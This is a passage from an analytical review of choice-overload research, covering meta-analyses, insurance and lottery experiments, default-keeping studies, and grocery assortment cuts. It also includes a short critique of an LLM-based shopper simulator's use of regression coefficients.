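An observation here is one comparison between a smaller set and a larger one on one outcome, so a single experiment can supply several. Zhang and Xu (2021) reused the data in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* and counted 21 articles. Dean and colleagues give 53, but 21 is probably right, because McShane and Böckenholt (2017), who also reanalysed the data in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, cite exactly 21 articles that report experiments on choice.

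Those 21 articles all appeared in journals, and six have Chernev or Goodman among their authors. The list does not include the thesis in which Scheibehenne reported his failed attempts to repeat the jam and chocolate experiments, but the 2010 collection included many unpublished manuscripts.

This difference alone would raise the 2015 estimate, because in the 2010 collection, apart from the consumption results, journal articles showed a small average harm from larger choice sets and unpublished work showed none. The 2015 data also excluded consumption outcomes, and with them the jelly-bean experiments that had most strongly favoured variety. A review of the remaining journal articles would therefore tend to find some overload even before sorting the experiments by condition.

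The observations were also small, averaging about 73 people each if nobody was counted twice. With 73 people split between two groups, an effect has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

### How they sorted the experiments

*Set Size and Donation Behavior* describes preference uncertainty as intrinsic, because people bring it to the choice, and task difficulty and set complexity as extrinsic, because they depend on how the choice is presented. It suggests that using pictures instead of text can also make the task harder.

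Researchers who have since used this scheme sometimes put the same feature under different conditions. The donation paper treats having to justify a choice as part of the difficulty of the task, while *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the chooser's goal.

Researchers disagree even more about the chooser's goal. Dean and colleagues give the example of a person who isn't committed to buying anything, and say this can increase overload. Misuraca and colleagues take the opposite view of people who are only browsing. Such disagreements matter because the estimated effect of a condition depends on which experiments a reviewer counts under it.

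### Separating set size from the conditions

A meta-regression can estimate the effect of set size and of each condition at the same time. In simplified form, it is

dᵢ = a + b₁Cᵢ + b₂Tᵢ + b₃Pᵢ + b₄Gᵢ + errorᵢ

where dᵢ is the effect size in observation i, and C, T, P and G are codes for the complexity of the set, the difficulty of the task, preference uncertainty and the chooser's goal. Each b is the change in the effect size when the code for that condition rises by one. The remaining number, a, is the effect of a larger set when all four codes are zero.

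Li and colleagues reproduce the 2015 regression's coefficients for set size (0.41) and complexity (0.55). By the usual conventions, 0.41 is a fairly substantial harm, since about 66% of people with the smaller set would be more satisfied than the average person with the larger one.

The effect these coefficients imply for a particular choice depends on how the reviewers numbered the conditions. The table shows the effect of a larger set under three common ways of coding complexity, with the other codes set to zero.

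| Codes for simple and complex sets | Simple set | Complex set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| −1 and 1 | −0.14 | 0.96 |

When the options are simple to compare, a larger set still does considerable harm if the codes are 0 and 1, but slightly helps if they are −1 and 1. A reader who sees only "0.41, significant" cannot tell which is true.

### What an overall effect means

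In Chernev's chocolate experiments, the effect was −0.36 for people with an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for the rest. A model that weights both groups equally produces an overall effect of 0.18, which would be statistically significant with enough participants.

But a shop's customers may not be split equally between the two kinds. If 80% have an ideal in mind, the average effect would be about −0.14, so the shop should stock more chocolates. If only 20% do, it would be about 0.50, and the shop should stock fewer. The two effects cancel out when two-thirds of customers have an ideal. Recruiting half of each kind is sensible in an experiment, but it doesn't show which kind of customer is more common.

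The same applies to all four conditions. Researchers set time limits, remove brand names or ask for explanations to see whether these produce overload. A model can estimate how the effect changes between such conditions, but finding out how often people choose under them requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

The results from 2010 and 2015 therefore do not have to conflict. The average of 0.02 describes a typical experiment in the 2010 collection, while the estimate of 0.41 describes an experiment, possibly hypothetical, in which every condition is coded zero. Part of the gap probably also comes from the exclusion of unpublished work.

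Chernev and colleagues presented their significant overall effect as contrary to earlier meta-analyses. The effect shows that experimenters can find conditions in which larger sets do harm, on average, across the journal articles reviewed, but it doesn't show that a shopkeeper or employer who adds options should expect harm.

### Whether the four conditions could be flukes

If none of the four conditions mattered, four independent tests would all be significant by chance only about six times in a million. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, provided that the reviewers had an unbiased sample of experiments and sorted them without knowing the results.

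Journals are more likely to publish an experiment on a condition if that condition made a difference. Suppose researchers test a condition that has no effect, with 40 people in each of four groups, and journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction. The published experiments would show an average difference of about 0.74 between the two halves, which is larger than the 0.55 for complexity. Anyone reviewing these experiments would conclude that the condition had a strong and highly significant effect, when it had none.

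This kind of selection exaggerates the effects of the conditions more than the overall effect. A result exaggerated by chance usually shows too much overload in one half of the experiment and too little in the other, so the average of the two halves changes little. Selection inflates the overall effect if journals also prefer experiments that show harm from larger sets, as they seem to have done in the 2010 collection.

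Reviewers also have more flexibility when they classify experiments after the results are known. A reviewer who knows that overload occurred when people had to explain their choices may be quicker to count explaining as a kind of difficulty. To rule this out, researchers could ask coders to classify the experiments from their methods alone, then test whether the codes predict the results of new experiments.

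The 99 observations are also not independent, because those from the same article share a laboratory, a procedure and often the same participants. The 21 articles contribute an average of nearly five observations each. If results from the same article had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 99 observations would contain about as much information about the overall effect as 47 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 45% wider than in an analysis that treated all 99 as independent.

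McShane and Böckenholt built a model that accounts for this nesting by grouping observations at five levels, including the condition, the group of participants, the study and, at the highest level, the paper. They found that all five levels were necessary, so results from the same paper resemble one another even after the model accounts for the lower levels. Comparisons within a paper, such as between simple and complex pens, are less affected because both sides share the laboratory's peculiarities.

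The evidence on the chooser's goal has another weakness. Zhang and Xu report that nearly all the experiments on goals measured "assortment choice", or whether people pick a smaller or larger menu to choose from. These experiments come from three articles, each written or co-written by Chernev or Goodman. Chernev and colleagues themselves left these articles out when they estimated the average effect, and without them only two observations on goals remain.

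As in Chernev's 2006 experiments, a choice between menus shows which one people want, but not whether the other would have harmed them. If overload means harm to the chooser, then the finding that goals affect overload is based almost entirely on an outcome that does not measure it.

The evidence for complexity, difficulty and preference uncertainty is better. It includes experiments in which researchers gave every participant a set of a given size and measured the outcome. For a few factors, such as the number of attributes, a second experiment supported the first. This makes the direction of these effects more believable than their size.

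### Whether the measures are interchangeable

Chernev and colleagues called satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching interchangeable because they found them equally powerful measures of choice overload. Dean and colleagues cite the review as showing that these measures are highly correlated, which would be a different finding. Regret and deferral, for example, can show the same average effect across experiments even if the people who feel regret are not the ones who put off choosing.

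The two measures can also depend on different conditions. In an invented example, a larger set reduces satisfaction by 0.5 among people who must choose quickly and by 0.1 among people who can take their time. It increases deferral by 0.1 in the first group, who have no time to hesitate, and by 0.5 in the second. The average effect is 0.3 on both measures, but a manager judging by satisfaction would conclude that time limits worsen overload, while one judging by deferral would conclude that they reduce it.

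McShane and Böckenholt found evidence of this kind of difference. In their reanalysis, the effect of set size varied substantially across six outcome measures and four conditions, and the differences between conditions appeared to depend on the measure. The results also varied more on some measures than on others.

This does not entirely refute the earlier claim, because the four measures that Chernev and colleagues considered interchangeable could still have similar average effects. The six measures also include assortment choice and option selection (what kind of option people pick), and some of the variation could come from those two.

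Measures can have similar averages without being interchangeable, though. If a condition changes regret more than deferral, a researcher who measures only one of them may miss or exaggerate the condition's effect. If results vary more on one measure, a single experiment with that measure is less useful for predicting the result of the next. Böckenholt co-wrote both papers, and McShane and Böckenholt thank Chernev for his support, so the finding is best seen as a correction from within the same group of researchers.

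Comparing satisfaction with deferral also depends on an arbitrary choice of formula. Satisfaction is a rating, while deferral is usually a yes or no, so reviewers have to convert one to the scale of the other. Zhang and Xu describe a common method, which multiplies the difference in log odds between the groups by √3/π, or about 0.55.

For shoppers who stopped at the Californian jam table, this method gives an effect size of about 1.49, while Scheibehenne and colleagues used 0.77 and Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.82. The formulas agree better when purchase rates are moderate. If 40% buy from the small set and 20% from the large one, this method gives 0.54 and Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.44. Still, a reviewer's choice of conversion alone could make deferral seem a more or less powerful measure of choice overload than satisfaction.

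### What counts as no effect

An effect of zero can mean different things too. When reviewers measure deferral, they treat an equal purchase rate in both groups as the absence of overload. Dean and colleagues argue that this test for overload is too strict, because more people should find something they like in a larger set. About 12% of passers-by in California bought jam when the table held six jams. If each jam had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, that chance would be about 2%, and about 40% of shoppers should have found a jam they liked among 24. A purchase rate of 12% at the larger table would then have indicated severe overload, but reviewers would have recorded an effect of zero in a meta-analysis.

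Dean and colleagues admit that independence is a strong assumption. Someone who dislikes jam will not buy any of the 24. But their argument also works without that assumption. Suppose 20% of shoppers would buy each of three jams if it were the only one on sale. If 40% buy when a shop stocks any two, no shopper can like more than one of the three well enough to buy it. All three together should therefore sell to 60%. If only 45% buy when all three are on sale, the usual comparison finds no overload, because 45% is more than 40%. Yet some people must have failed to buy a jam that they would have bought from a smaller selection.

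This test needs data on several smaller sets, and few researchers have collected enough. Dean and colleagues identified 32 studies in 19 papers that used the default to measure overload. In 20 of these studies, people chose from only one smaller set. The other 12 used several smaller sets but collected only a few choices from each.

If they are right, meta-analyses underestimate how often a larger set makes some people give up on a good option. That would not change the net effect. A shopkeeper whose sales rise from 40% to 45% has gained by adding the third jam, even though she gained less than the theory predicts. The 2010 average estimated net effects, and a net effect of zero could mean that harms and benefits cancel out.

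### None of the measures is decision quality

An employee who switches from an expensive insurance plan to a cheaper one with the same cover has made a better decision, but Chernev and colleagues (2015) count such switching as a sign of overload. Agreement among their four measures therefore cannot show that people with more options choose worse.

Confusion between the two has already entered software. Li and colleagues built a simulated shopper called Hesitator to test sales chatbots. It is based on a large language model, with an extra module that uses the 2015 regression to decide whether the shopper hesitates. The module rates the choice on each condition, combines the ratings into an effect size d, and converts that into a probability of buying:

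P = sin²(arcsin √0.5 − d/2)

If d is zero, the shopper accepts a suitable product half the time. The probability falls to 30% if d is 0.41 and to 9% if d is 0.96. Because these probabilities differ so widely, it matters a lot whether 0.41 describes an easy choice or an average one.

Without the module, simulated shoppers did not become more hesitant as the choice became harder. In one existing simulator, they bought electronics in 60% of sessions under low overload and 70% under severe overload. With the module, the rate fell from 90% under low overload to 35% under severe overload. Li and colleagues describe this as a correction of unrealistic behaviour. They built the module to produce the decline, however, so the result is not further evidence that people behave this way.

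They also compare the simulator's purchase rate with research from 1974 on how consumers' decisions first improve and then worsen as they receive more information. The two curves have similar shapes, but a purchase is not necessarily a good decision. A simulated shopper who declines an overpriced camera decides well but lowers the purchase rate.

Li and colleagues also appear to apply the regression coefficients incorrectly. They convert each rating into an effect size taken from the range found in earlier studies, then multiply that effect size by the coefficient for that condition. But each coefficient is already the change in effect size for one step of the condition's code, so it should be multiplied by that code instead.

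### Whether a moving peak explains the pattern

Zhang and Xu used the same data to ask what relationship between set size and satisfaction could make experiments disagree so much, rather than which conditions matter. They considered three possibilities. Satisfaction might only rise or only fall as options are added, with conditions determining which. It might rise to a peak and then fall, with conditions changing how steeply. Or conditions might move the peak, so that some people do best with 10 options and others with 20.

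An experiment with two set sizes cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Many experiments with different set sizes might, because the sizes at which results should disagree most depend on which possibility is true. The next table shows an invented example in which satisfaction rises by a fixed amount with each option up to the peak, then falls by the same amount with each further option. Each cell shows the change in satisfaction from the smaller set to the larger one under two conditions, so here a positive number means the larger set did better.

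| Sets compared | Peak at 10 or at 20 options | Peak at 15, steep or shallow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0.8 |
| 10 and 20 | −10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 24 and 30 | −6 and −6 | −6 and −1.2 |

If two conditions differ in the set size at which satisfaction peaks, experiments find similar effects of adding an option to very small or very large sets, but different effects for sets in between. If the conditions differ only in how steeply satisfaction rises and falls, the effects are similar for mid-sized sets and different for very small and very large ones. If satisfaction rose in a straight line under one condition and fell in a straight line under the other, the effect of each added option would differ by the same amount at every set size.

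Zhang and Xu therefore divided each effect size by the number of options added, so that comparisons with a wide gap would not dominate. They grouped observations by the average of the two set sizes and calculated the standard deviation within each group. The standard deviation was 0.035 for comparisons averaging around five options, between 0.09 and 0.19 for those averaging 10 to 12, and 0.02 for those averaging 19. Effects varied most at the middle set sizes, which fits a moving peak.

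They call this strong evidence that choice overload exists, because satisfaction must fall beyond its peak. In simulations, their method never detected a moving peak in 16,000 attempts where there was no peak. It wrongly detected one less than 1% of the time when the peak was fixed, and correctly detected one 94% of the time when the peak moved.

But the simulations had much less random error than the real experiments. Most had none, and in the rest it was at most a tenth of the average effect. In the actual data, an observation with 73 people has a standard error of about 0.23. When Simonsohn and colleagues divided the 2010 results by direction, the averages were only 0.30 and −0.25, so random error in a typical experiment is nearly as large as the effects. Even when the error was only a tenth of the average effect, the method detected a moving peak just 53% to 82% of the time in the cases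 that Zhang and Xu had found hardest. Its false-alarm rate with realistic errors is unknown.

The highest value also seems to be based on few observations. The standard deviation is 0.188 for comparisons whose average number of options is within 1.5 of 12, but it falls to 0.104 when Zhang and Xu widen the range to within 2 of 12.

A more basic problem is that researchers do not assign set sizes to conditions at random. None of the observations on difficult tasks had an average set size between 6.5 and 16, and those on complex sets used only two pairs of sizes. Chernev's chocolate experiments compared four options with 16, for an average of ten, and he designed them to show that the effect could reverse. If researchers who study reversals favour sets of about this size, results will vary most at intermediate set sizes, whatever the shape of the underlying relationship.

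Zhang and Xu also split the 611 people who chose chocolate bars online in the experiment by Moser and colleagues into many small artificial studies, then applied their method to these. Satisfaction appeared highest between 24 and 50 bars, although the differences were not statistically reliable. If satisfaction peaked near 10 or 12 options for most choices, as the main analysis might suggest, it should have fallen steadily from the smallest set, which had 12 bars.

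A peak that moves is consistent with both results, but also with almost any other result unless the theory predicts where the peak should be. Zhang and Xu do predict that familiarity with the products will move the peak towards larger sets, and that browsing will flatten the curve without moving it much. They acknowledge that their method cannot measure how far a condition moves the peak. To measure this, researchers would need to test several set sizes on people who know the product and people who do not, with enough participants at each size to locate both peaks.

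If they are right that the peak moves, there is no single number of options at which overload begins. A moving peak would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found that the size of the larger set predicted so little. A set of 24 would be too large for some people and too small for others, and the two effects would cancel out.

### Broader reviews

According to New Neuromarketing's *The Ultimate Guide to Product Assortment Psychology in 2022*, Sethuraman and other retail researchers pooled a wider range of work, analysing 177 studies from 95 academic papers published between 1970 and 2021. They found that large assortments can have good or bad consequences, depending on the product category, the type of store and the shopper.

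These conditions are more useful to retailers than those in the 2015 review, because retailers know what kind of store they run but can't easily tell how uncertain their customers' preferences are. They are less useful for explaining why overload happens. Supermarkets and specialist shops differ in their customers, prices and layout as well as in how hard it is to choose, so a difference between them could have many causes. What is good for a shop, such as higher sales, may also not be good for the customer.

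Misuraca and colleagues reviewed the research again in 2024, without calculating an average effect. They covered both the harms of choice and its benefits, which include better performance, more motivation and greater life satisfaction. They argue that choice makes people unhappy when the difficulty of the task exceeds their mental resources. This is plausible but hard to test unless someone measures those resources separately, because otherwise the only sign that a task was too difficult is that people were unhappy with it.

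Their review is a useful guide to which conditions researchers have studied. It can't establish which of them affect choice overload, because a qualitative review does not weight experiments by size or estimate how many failures went unpublished. It also draws on much of the same literature as the 2015 meta-analysis, so it does not independently confirm the four conditions.

The main dispute has changed little since 2015. In a version of their paper dated August 2026, Dean and colleagues still rely on the 2010 and 2015 meta-analyses to summarize the evidence, and describe the existence and scope of choice overload as "far from established".

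## Experiments in which one answer is better

Some researchers have scored decision quality by using options that differ in price or payoff and giving people enough information to work out which is best. In the six experiments in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable*, for example, people imagined buying health insurance for a family of three. They learned how many doctor visits and how much out-of-pocket spending to expect, then chose one plan from a set of four and another from a set of eight. Once the family's needs are fixed, anyone can calculate what each plan would cost and score the choice.

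### Medicare drug plans

Several of these experiments concern Medicare Part D, the American programme that subsidises prescription-drug cover for older people. In 2009, Yaniv Hanoch, Thomas Rice and colleagues published one with 192 healthy adults in Claremont, California, half of them aged 65 or over. People with more plans to choose from gave fewer correct answers. According to HealthDay's *Data Overload May Complicate Insurance Choices*, participants aged 65 and over were 59% less likely than younger people to identify the cheapest plan, but almost twice as likely to be confident in their choice.

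Hanoch, Wood and colleagues followed this up in *Choosing the Right Medicare Prescription Drug Plan*, using 150 people and sets of three or nine plans. *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing* (Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues, 2013) then tested the same set sizes on 70 medical students and junior doctors, because many patients expect their doctor to help them choose. The trainees averaged 10.4 out of 11 on a numeracy test, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

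Each trainee chose a plan for a fictional friend called Bill. Boxes on the screen hid details such as the premium and the estimated annual cost, and each box opened only while the mouse was over it.

| | Three plans | Nine plans |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who chose the cheapest plan | 67.3% | 32.8% |
| People who would choose it by guessing | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Average overpayment per year | $60.00 | $128.51 |

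With nine plans, the trainees spent slightly less time on each detail than with the shorter list (0.79 seconds versus 0.91). They were also more likely to compare all the plans on one feature before moving to the next, which is an efficient way to find the lowest cost. Even so, they chose the cheapest plan half as often.

The researchers scored only the annual cost, although Bill had also asked for a company he knew and could trust. A trainee who paid a little more for a familiar company may have served Bill well and still been marked wrong. A longer list includes more companies that a trainee might prefer for this reason, so the scoring could explain some of the drop.

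Barnes and colleagues report that the odds of choosing the cheapest plan were 10.75 times as high with three plans as with nine (95% range 2.4 to 49), after adjusting for numeracy, training and search strategy. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone who guesses has odds of 1 to 2 with three plans and 1 to 8 with nine, so a guesser's odds are also higher with three plans, by a factor of four. Before adjustment, the trainees' odds were 4.2 times as high with three plans as with nine.

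Whether the trainees appear to have chosen less skilfully from nine plans than from three depends on how we adjust for guesswork. They were twice as likely as a guesser to be right with three plans and three times as likely with nine, which suggests more skill with the longer list. But they made 51% fewer errors than a guesser would with three plans and only 24% fewer with nine, which suggests the opposite.

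The overpayments are more informative, but their interpretation depends on the price of the cheapest plan in each set. If that price was the same in both sets, the trainees paid about $69 a year more when they had nine plans. If the set of nine included a plan at least $100 cheaper than any in the set of three, they spent less even though they overpaid by more.

Bundorf and Szrek (2010), in *Choice set size and decision making*, randomly assigned people aged 65 and over to sets of two, five, ten or 16 drug plans. People offered more plans were more likely to end up with one close to their ideal, but also more likely to find the decision difficult. Because participants judged the plans by their own standards, this finding is closer to one about satisfaction and effort than about decision quality.

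Changing how plan information is presented can help people find a cheaper plan without reducing the number of plans. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans* describes three randomised experiments with a simplified version of Medicare's comparison website. People more often chose cheaper plans when the site gave one personal estimate of annual cost instead of separate premiums, deductibles and co-payments. The review cites these experiments as a sign that fewer options could help, but they varied the presentation of costs rather than the number of plans.

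### Why the share of correct answers misleads

The share of people who pick the best option falls almost automatically as options are added. Someone who guesses has a one in three chance of picking the best of three options, but only a one in 20 chance with 20. People who make some effort face the same problem. Suppose again that each option's value is a random number between 0 and 1. One person guesses, another inspects three options at random and takes the best of them, and a third inspects up to six and takes the best of those.

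| | Finds the best of 3 | Finds the best of 20 | Average value from 3 | Average value from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 33% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inspects three | 100% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inspects up to six | 100% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.86 |

All three are much less likely to find the best option among 20, but on average none of them ends up with a worse option, and the person who inspects six ends up with a better one. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physician trainees chose from sets of three, ten and 20 drug plans, and accuracy fell as the sets grew. That result alone doesn't show whether larger sets led people to worse, equally good or better plans.

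Measuring the loss relative to the best available option does not solve the problem if the added options can be better than the original ones. The guesser in the table gets 0.50 on average with either three or 20 options, but the average loss grows from 0.25 to 0.45 only because the best option is better in the larger set.

Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the average value of what people obtained, in the same units for every set size. For insurance, this would be the total amount people pay for a given level of cover. To find out how well people chose from a particular set, researchers can also calculate

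(V − R) / (B − R)

where V is the average value people obtained, R is the average value of all the options in the set, and B is the value of the best one. The result is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who always finds the best option. For the person who inspects up to six, it falls from 1 with three options to 0.79 with 20, while V rises from 0.75 to 0.86. She makes less complete use of the larger set but is better off with it, at least before counting the effort of three more inspections.

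### Sixteen lotteries

In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014) recruited 111 people online, with an average age of 48, to choose among 16 lotteries. Each lottery listed some of the numbers from 1 to 12 and paid $25 if the computer drew a card with one of those numbers from a deck of 100. The deck held more cards of some numbers than of others, so people had to add up how many cards each lottery covered. The best lottery covered about 80 cards and the worst about 34. Every lottery paid the same prize, so the one most likely to pay was best for anyone who wanted the money, whatever their attitude to risk.

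When people saw all 16 lotteries at once, 23% picked the best. In other tasks they saw four at a time and picked the best of the four 47% of the time. Besedeš and colleagues describe the difference as consistent with choice overload. The results differ when performance is measured by the chance of winning $25.

| | Four lotteries | Sixteen lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| People who picked the best | 47% | 23% |
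| Chance of winning with the best | 70% | 79% |
| Chance of winning with the one people picked | 62% | 65% |
| Chance of winning with a random one | 56% | 56% |
| (V − R) / (B − R) | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The figures for four lotteries are based on the assumption that the four were a random selection from the 16. People were half as likely to pick the best lottery from 16 as from four, but the one they picked was, if anything, slightly more likely to pay. They captured about the same share of the possible gain from each set, so there is no sign that they chose less skilfully from the larger one.

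This comparison is approximate because the researchers averaged the losses for sets of four over several rounds, including some in which people saw lotteries they had already picked, and rounded them to whole percentage points. A difference of three points in the chance of winning could therefore be partly due to the averaging and rounding. People also spent about 89 seconds on 16 lotteries and less than 30 on each set of four. Still, the figures show that a large fall in accuracy need not mean a fall in decision quality.

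Age made no reliable difference. The researchers' estimate implies that a 70-year-old would pick the best lottery about eight percentage points less often than a 30-year-old, but the margin of error is roughly 16 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable decline. In experiments the same team published in 2012, accuracy fell as options were added and fell more steeply among older people. The difference by education was clearer in the later experiment, where people who had studied beyond high school picked the best lottery about 20 percentage points more often than those who had not.

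### Choosing in rounds

Besedeš and colleagues used sets of four to test whether people would do better if they worked through all 16 lotteries in stages. Each person tried three methods in random order. In one, all 16 lotteries appeared at once. In another, people picked one of four, then compared it with three new ones, and continued until they had seen all 16. In the third, a tournament, people picked one lottery from each of four groups and then chose among the four winners.

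| Method | Picked the best | Average loss in chance of winning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 at once | 23% | 14 points | 89 seconds |
| Keep one and add three | 25% | 14 points | 124 seconds |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 points | 142 seconds |

The tournament increased accuracy by 13 percentage points, but it increased the chance of winning by only about two. With a $25 prize, those two points are worth about 50 cents, and gaining them took 53 seconds of extra work. The statistical evidence is also weaker for the improvement in winnings (p = 0.047) than for the improvement in accuracy (p = 0.011). In a choice between pension funds, a two-point improvement could be worth far more than the extra minute spent choosing.

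Keeping one lottery and adding three took nearly as long as the tournament and brought almost no benefit. People tended to stay with the lottery they already had. The researchers estimated that having picked a lottery in the previous round influenced people as much as a chance of winning ten percentage points higher, so they were about as likely to keep a lottery with a 70% chance as to switch to one with an 80% chance. In the final round of the tournament, people had already picked every lottery once, so none had this advantage.

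The tournament also requires fewer correct decisions. To end up with the best lottery, a person has to pick it in its group and again in the final. Under the other method, someone who sees it in the first round has to pick it five times. If errors were independent across rounds, people's accuracy within rounds would lead 23% of them to the best lottery in the tournament and 16% under the other method. In fact, 36% and 25% ended up with it, so people who recognised the best lottery once tended to recognise it again.

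Georgia Tech, where Besedeš works, turned the tournament into everyday advice, suggesting that people divide their options into piles, pick the best from each, and choose among the winners. However, Schneider, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, also used sets of 16 options with an objective ranking and found that people did better when they saw options together than when they saw them separately. A tournament still lets people compare options directly, but only up to four at a time.

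People did not like the tournament much. After trying all three methods, 59 of the 111 preferred to see everything at once and 23 preferred the tournament, which 56 ranked last. Of the 30 people who had done best in the tournament, 22 still preferred to see all 16 at once. The time it took does not seem to be the reason, because this preference was about as common among those for whom the tournament was relatively quick.

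People may have been unable to tell which method worked. After each task, they learned whether they had won $25, but picking the best lottery still loses one time in five, and picking the worst wins one time in three. People also learn little about which method suits them from trying each one once. Besedeš and colleagues warn that people who can choose their own method may choose badly, and the experiment supports this to the extent that most people passed over the method with the best average results.

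### Keeping the default when something better is available

The lottery experiments required everyone to choose, but Dean and colleagues studied deferral, in a task where they knew how much money it cost. In 2022 they gave 1,832 people online a default worth seven points, at 50 cents a point, and up to 12 alternatives. Each alternative was a sum of four numbers written in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two". Of the 12 sums, one was worth ten points, one eight, one seven, and nine less than seven. Everyone chose once from all 13 options and nine times from smaller sets, which contained the default and one or two sums.

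The relevant comparison is between the full set and the smaller sets that contained an option better than the default. Most of the smaller sets contained nothing better, so people were right to keep the default. The usual comparison includes those sets and shows no overload, because 22% of people kept the default in the full set, compared with an average of 71% in the smaller ones.

| Options besides the default | Kept the default |
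|---|---|
| The eight-point sum | 9% |
| The ten-point sum | 10% |
| Both of these | 11% |
| The ten-point sum and one no better than the default | 15% |
| The eight-point sum and one no better than the default | 18% |
| All 12 sums | 22% |

On the standard view, the figure for the full set should be no higher than the lowest figure for any smaller set. With 78 smaller sets, the lowest figure will be low partly by luck, so Dean and colleagues multiplied their p-value by 78, which still gave only 0.00003. Only 15 of the 78 smaller sets had a significantly lower figure than the full set, so a researcher who had compared the full set with one smaller set picked at random would probably have missed the effect.

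They also applied the stricter test they had proposed for shops selling several jams, checking whether any mixture of people with fixed preferences could have produced all the results together. No mixture could, even when they left out the full set, because too many people kept the default when there were three options. When the only options were the default and the eight-point sum, 9% kept the default. Adding one useless sum doubled that share to 18%.

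Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a task they expected to produce overload, so their result is little evidence of how common overload is. When they applied their tests to an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in which people chose from every subset of six lotteries along with a default, they found no overload. Dean and colleagues suggest that the default in that experiment may have been too obviously bad for people to keep.

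### Whether keeping the default was a mistake

Keeping the default can be a reasonable response to the effort of doing sums. Working out one of the 12 sums, picked at random, would improve on the default by a third of a point on average, or 17 cents. Because only one of a person's ten choices counted for payment, working out that sum was worth less than two cents.

Suppose that someone is willing to work out six sums before she gets tired. With only one sum on the screen, she works it out and takes it if it is better than the default. With 12, the chance that her six include neither of the two better ones is

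6/12 × 5/11 = 0.23

so she keeps the default 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants did. (Since about 10% of participants kept the default even when the only alternative was better, the rest probably worked out slightly more than six.) She has more unexamined sums in front of her, but she has no reason to think that the next one is worth her trouble.

Dean and colleagues accept this kind of explanation, saying that their results are plausibly due to rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of paying attention against the effort it takes. Since they define overload by what people choose, they would describe rational inattention as a cause of overload, not an alternative to it. Their design cannot rule out an explanation based on the effort of searching, because it does not record which sums people worked out. To rule it out, researchers would need options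 that people can evaluate at a glance.

In de Lara and Dean's later experiment, people uncovered sums one at a time, so those who gave up during the search can be distinguished from those who never began. When a set contained an option better than the default, 9% of people kept the default with one alternative, 38% with ten, 41% with 15 and 44% with 20. On average, the larger sets raised the share who kept the default by 32 percentage points.

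Half of that increase (16 points) came from people who started to search but stopped before they uncovered anything better. Only 4 points came from people who uncovered nothing, as they would if the length of the list had put them off. The other 12 points came from people who uncovered a better sum but kept the default. They may have miscalculated or clicked through the sums without working them out, and in the second case some of them belong in one of the other groups.

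The August 2026 version of the paper by Dean and colleagues adds a benchmark missing from the 2022 draft, the rational shortlist method. In this model, people discard some options by one rule and then pick the best of the rest by another. Someone might take the ten-point sum when it is the only alternative to the default, but discard it when a second sum looks larger at first glance. If the second sum proves to be worth less than the default, she keeps the default.

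Given how people chose from the smaller sets, a population of such choosers could have kept the default in the full set at least 87% of the time. By this benchmark, 22% is not overload. But this conclusion rests on a model in which it is normal for a useless option to make people pass over a better one. Someone who loses three points this way is still worse off, even if the model can explain her choice.

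Whether people earned less from the full set depends on which smaller set it is compared with. With only the default and the eight-point sum, they earned an average of 7.9 points. With all 13 options, they would have earned more than that if those who gave up the default averaged at least 8.2, which is possible because one sum was worth ten. But with only the default and the ten-point sum, they earned an average of 9.7, and the full set's average would have been 9.3 even if everyone who gave up the default had found the ten-point sum.

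## Evidence from shops, pensions, insurance, elections and surveys

Evidence from real markets covers more people and more money than laboratory experiments do, but it is harder to tell whether a longer list of options caused what happened. Outside the laboratory, shopkeepers, employers or lawmakers, rather than researchers, decide who gets the longer list, often for reasons connected with the people choosing.

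### Shops

American grocers began cutting slow-selling items in the early 1990s to save money. *The Effect of Product Assortment Changes on Customer Retention* (Borle, Boatwright and colleagues, 2005) reviews the first studies of these cuts, which suggested that they did little harm to sales. The Food Marketing Institute found no significant fall in sales after cuts in six product categories at three chains. Drèze and colleagues found that sales in eight categories rose by nearly 4% after experimenters deleted 10% of the less popular items. However, the experimenters also gave the best sellers more shelf space, which could have raised sales on its own.

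Boatwright and Nunes (2001), in *Reducing Assortment*, studied an online grocer that had cut its range for some customers. In a 2004 correction, they estimated that sales across 42 categories rose by 1.5%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the cut had no reliable effect. Iyengar and Kamenica (2010), in *Choice Proliferation, Simplicity Seeking, and Asset Allocation*, still cited the original paper as evidence that people can become less willing to buy when they have more options.

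Borle and colleagues, including Boatwright and Nunes, then analysed every category the grocer sold. For the last six months of a 13-month period, the grocer offered 840 households a reduced range and 378 households the full one. It removed 57% of the items in the average category, which had brought in only about 20% of its revenue.

The cut lengthened the time between orders by 25%, so customers placed about 20% fewer orders, and it reduced spending per order by 4.8%. Together, these changes imply that total spending fell by nearly a quarter. The deleted items had brought in less than that, so customers must also have bought less of what remained.

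The two results differ because Boatwright and Nunes had looked mainly at things people buy often, such as milk, bread and cereal. When Borle and colleagues applied their own model to those categories, households bought less often but the amounts did not change. When they kept the earlier study's households but included all categories, both frequency and amounts fell. The cut reduced sales more in categories that people buy from less often. Sales fell by a further 2.2 percentage points for each extra day that usually passed between purchases in a category.

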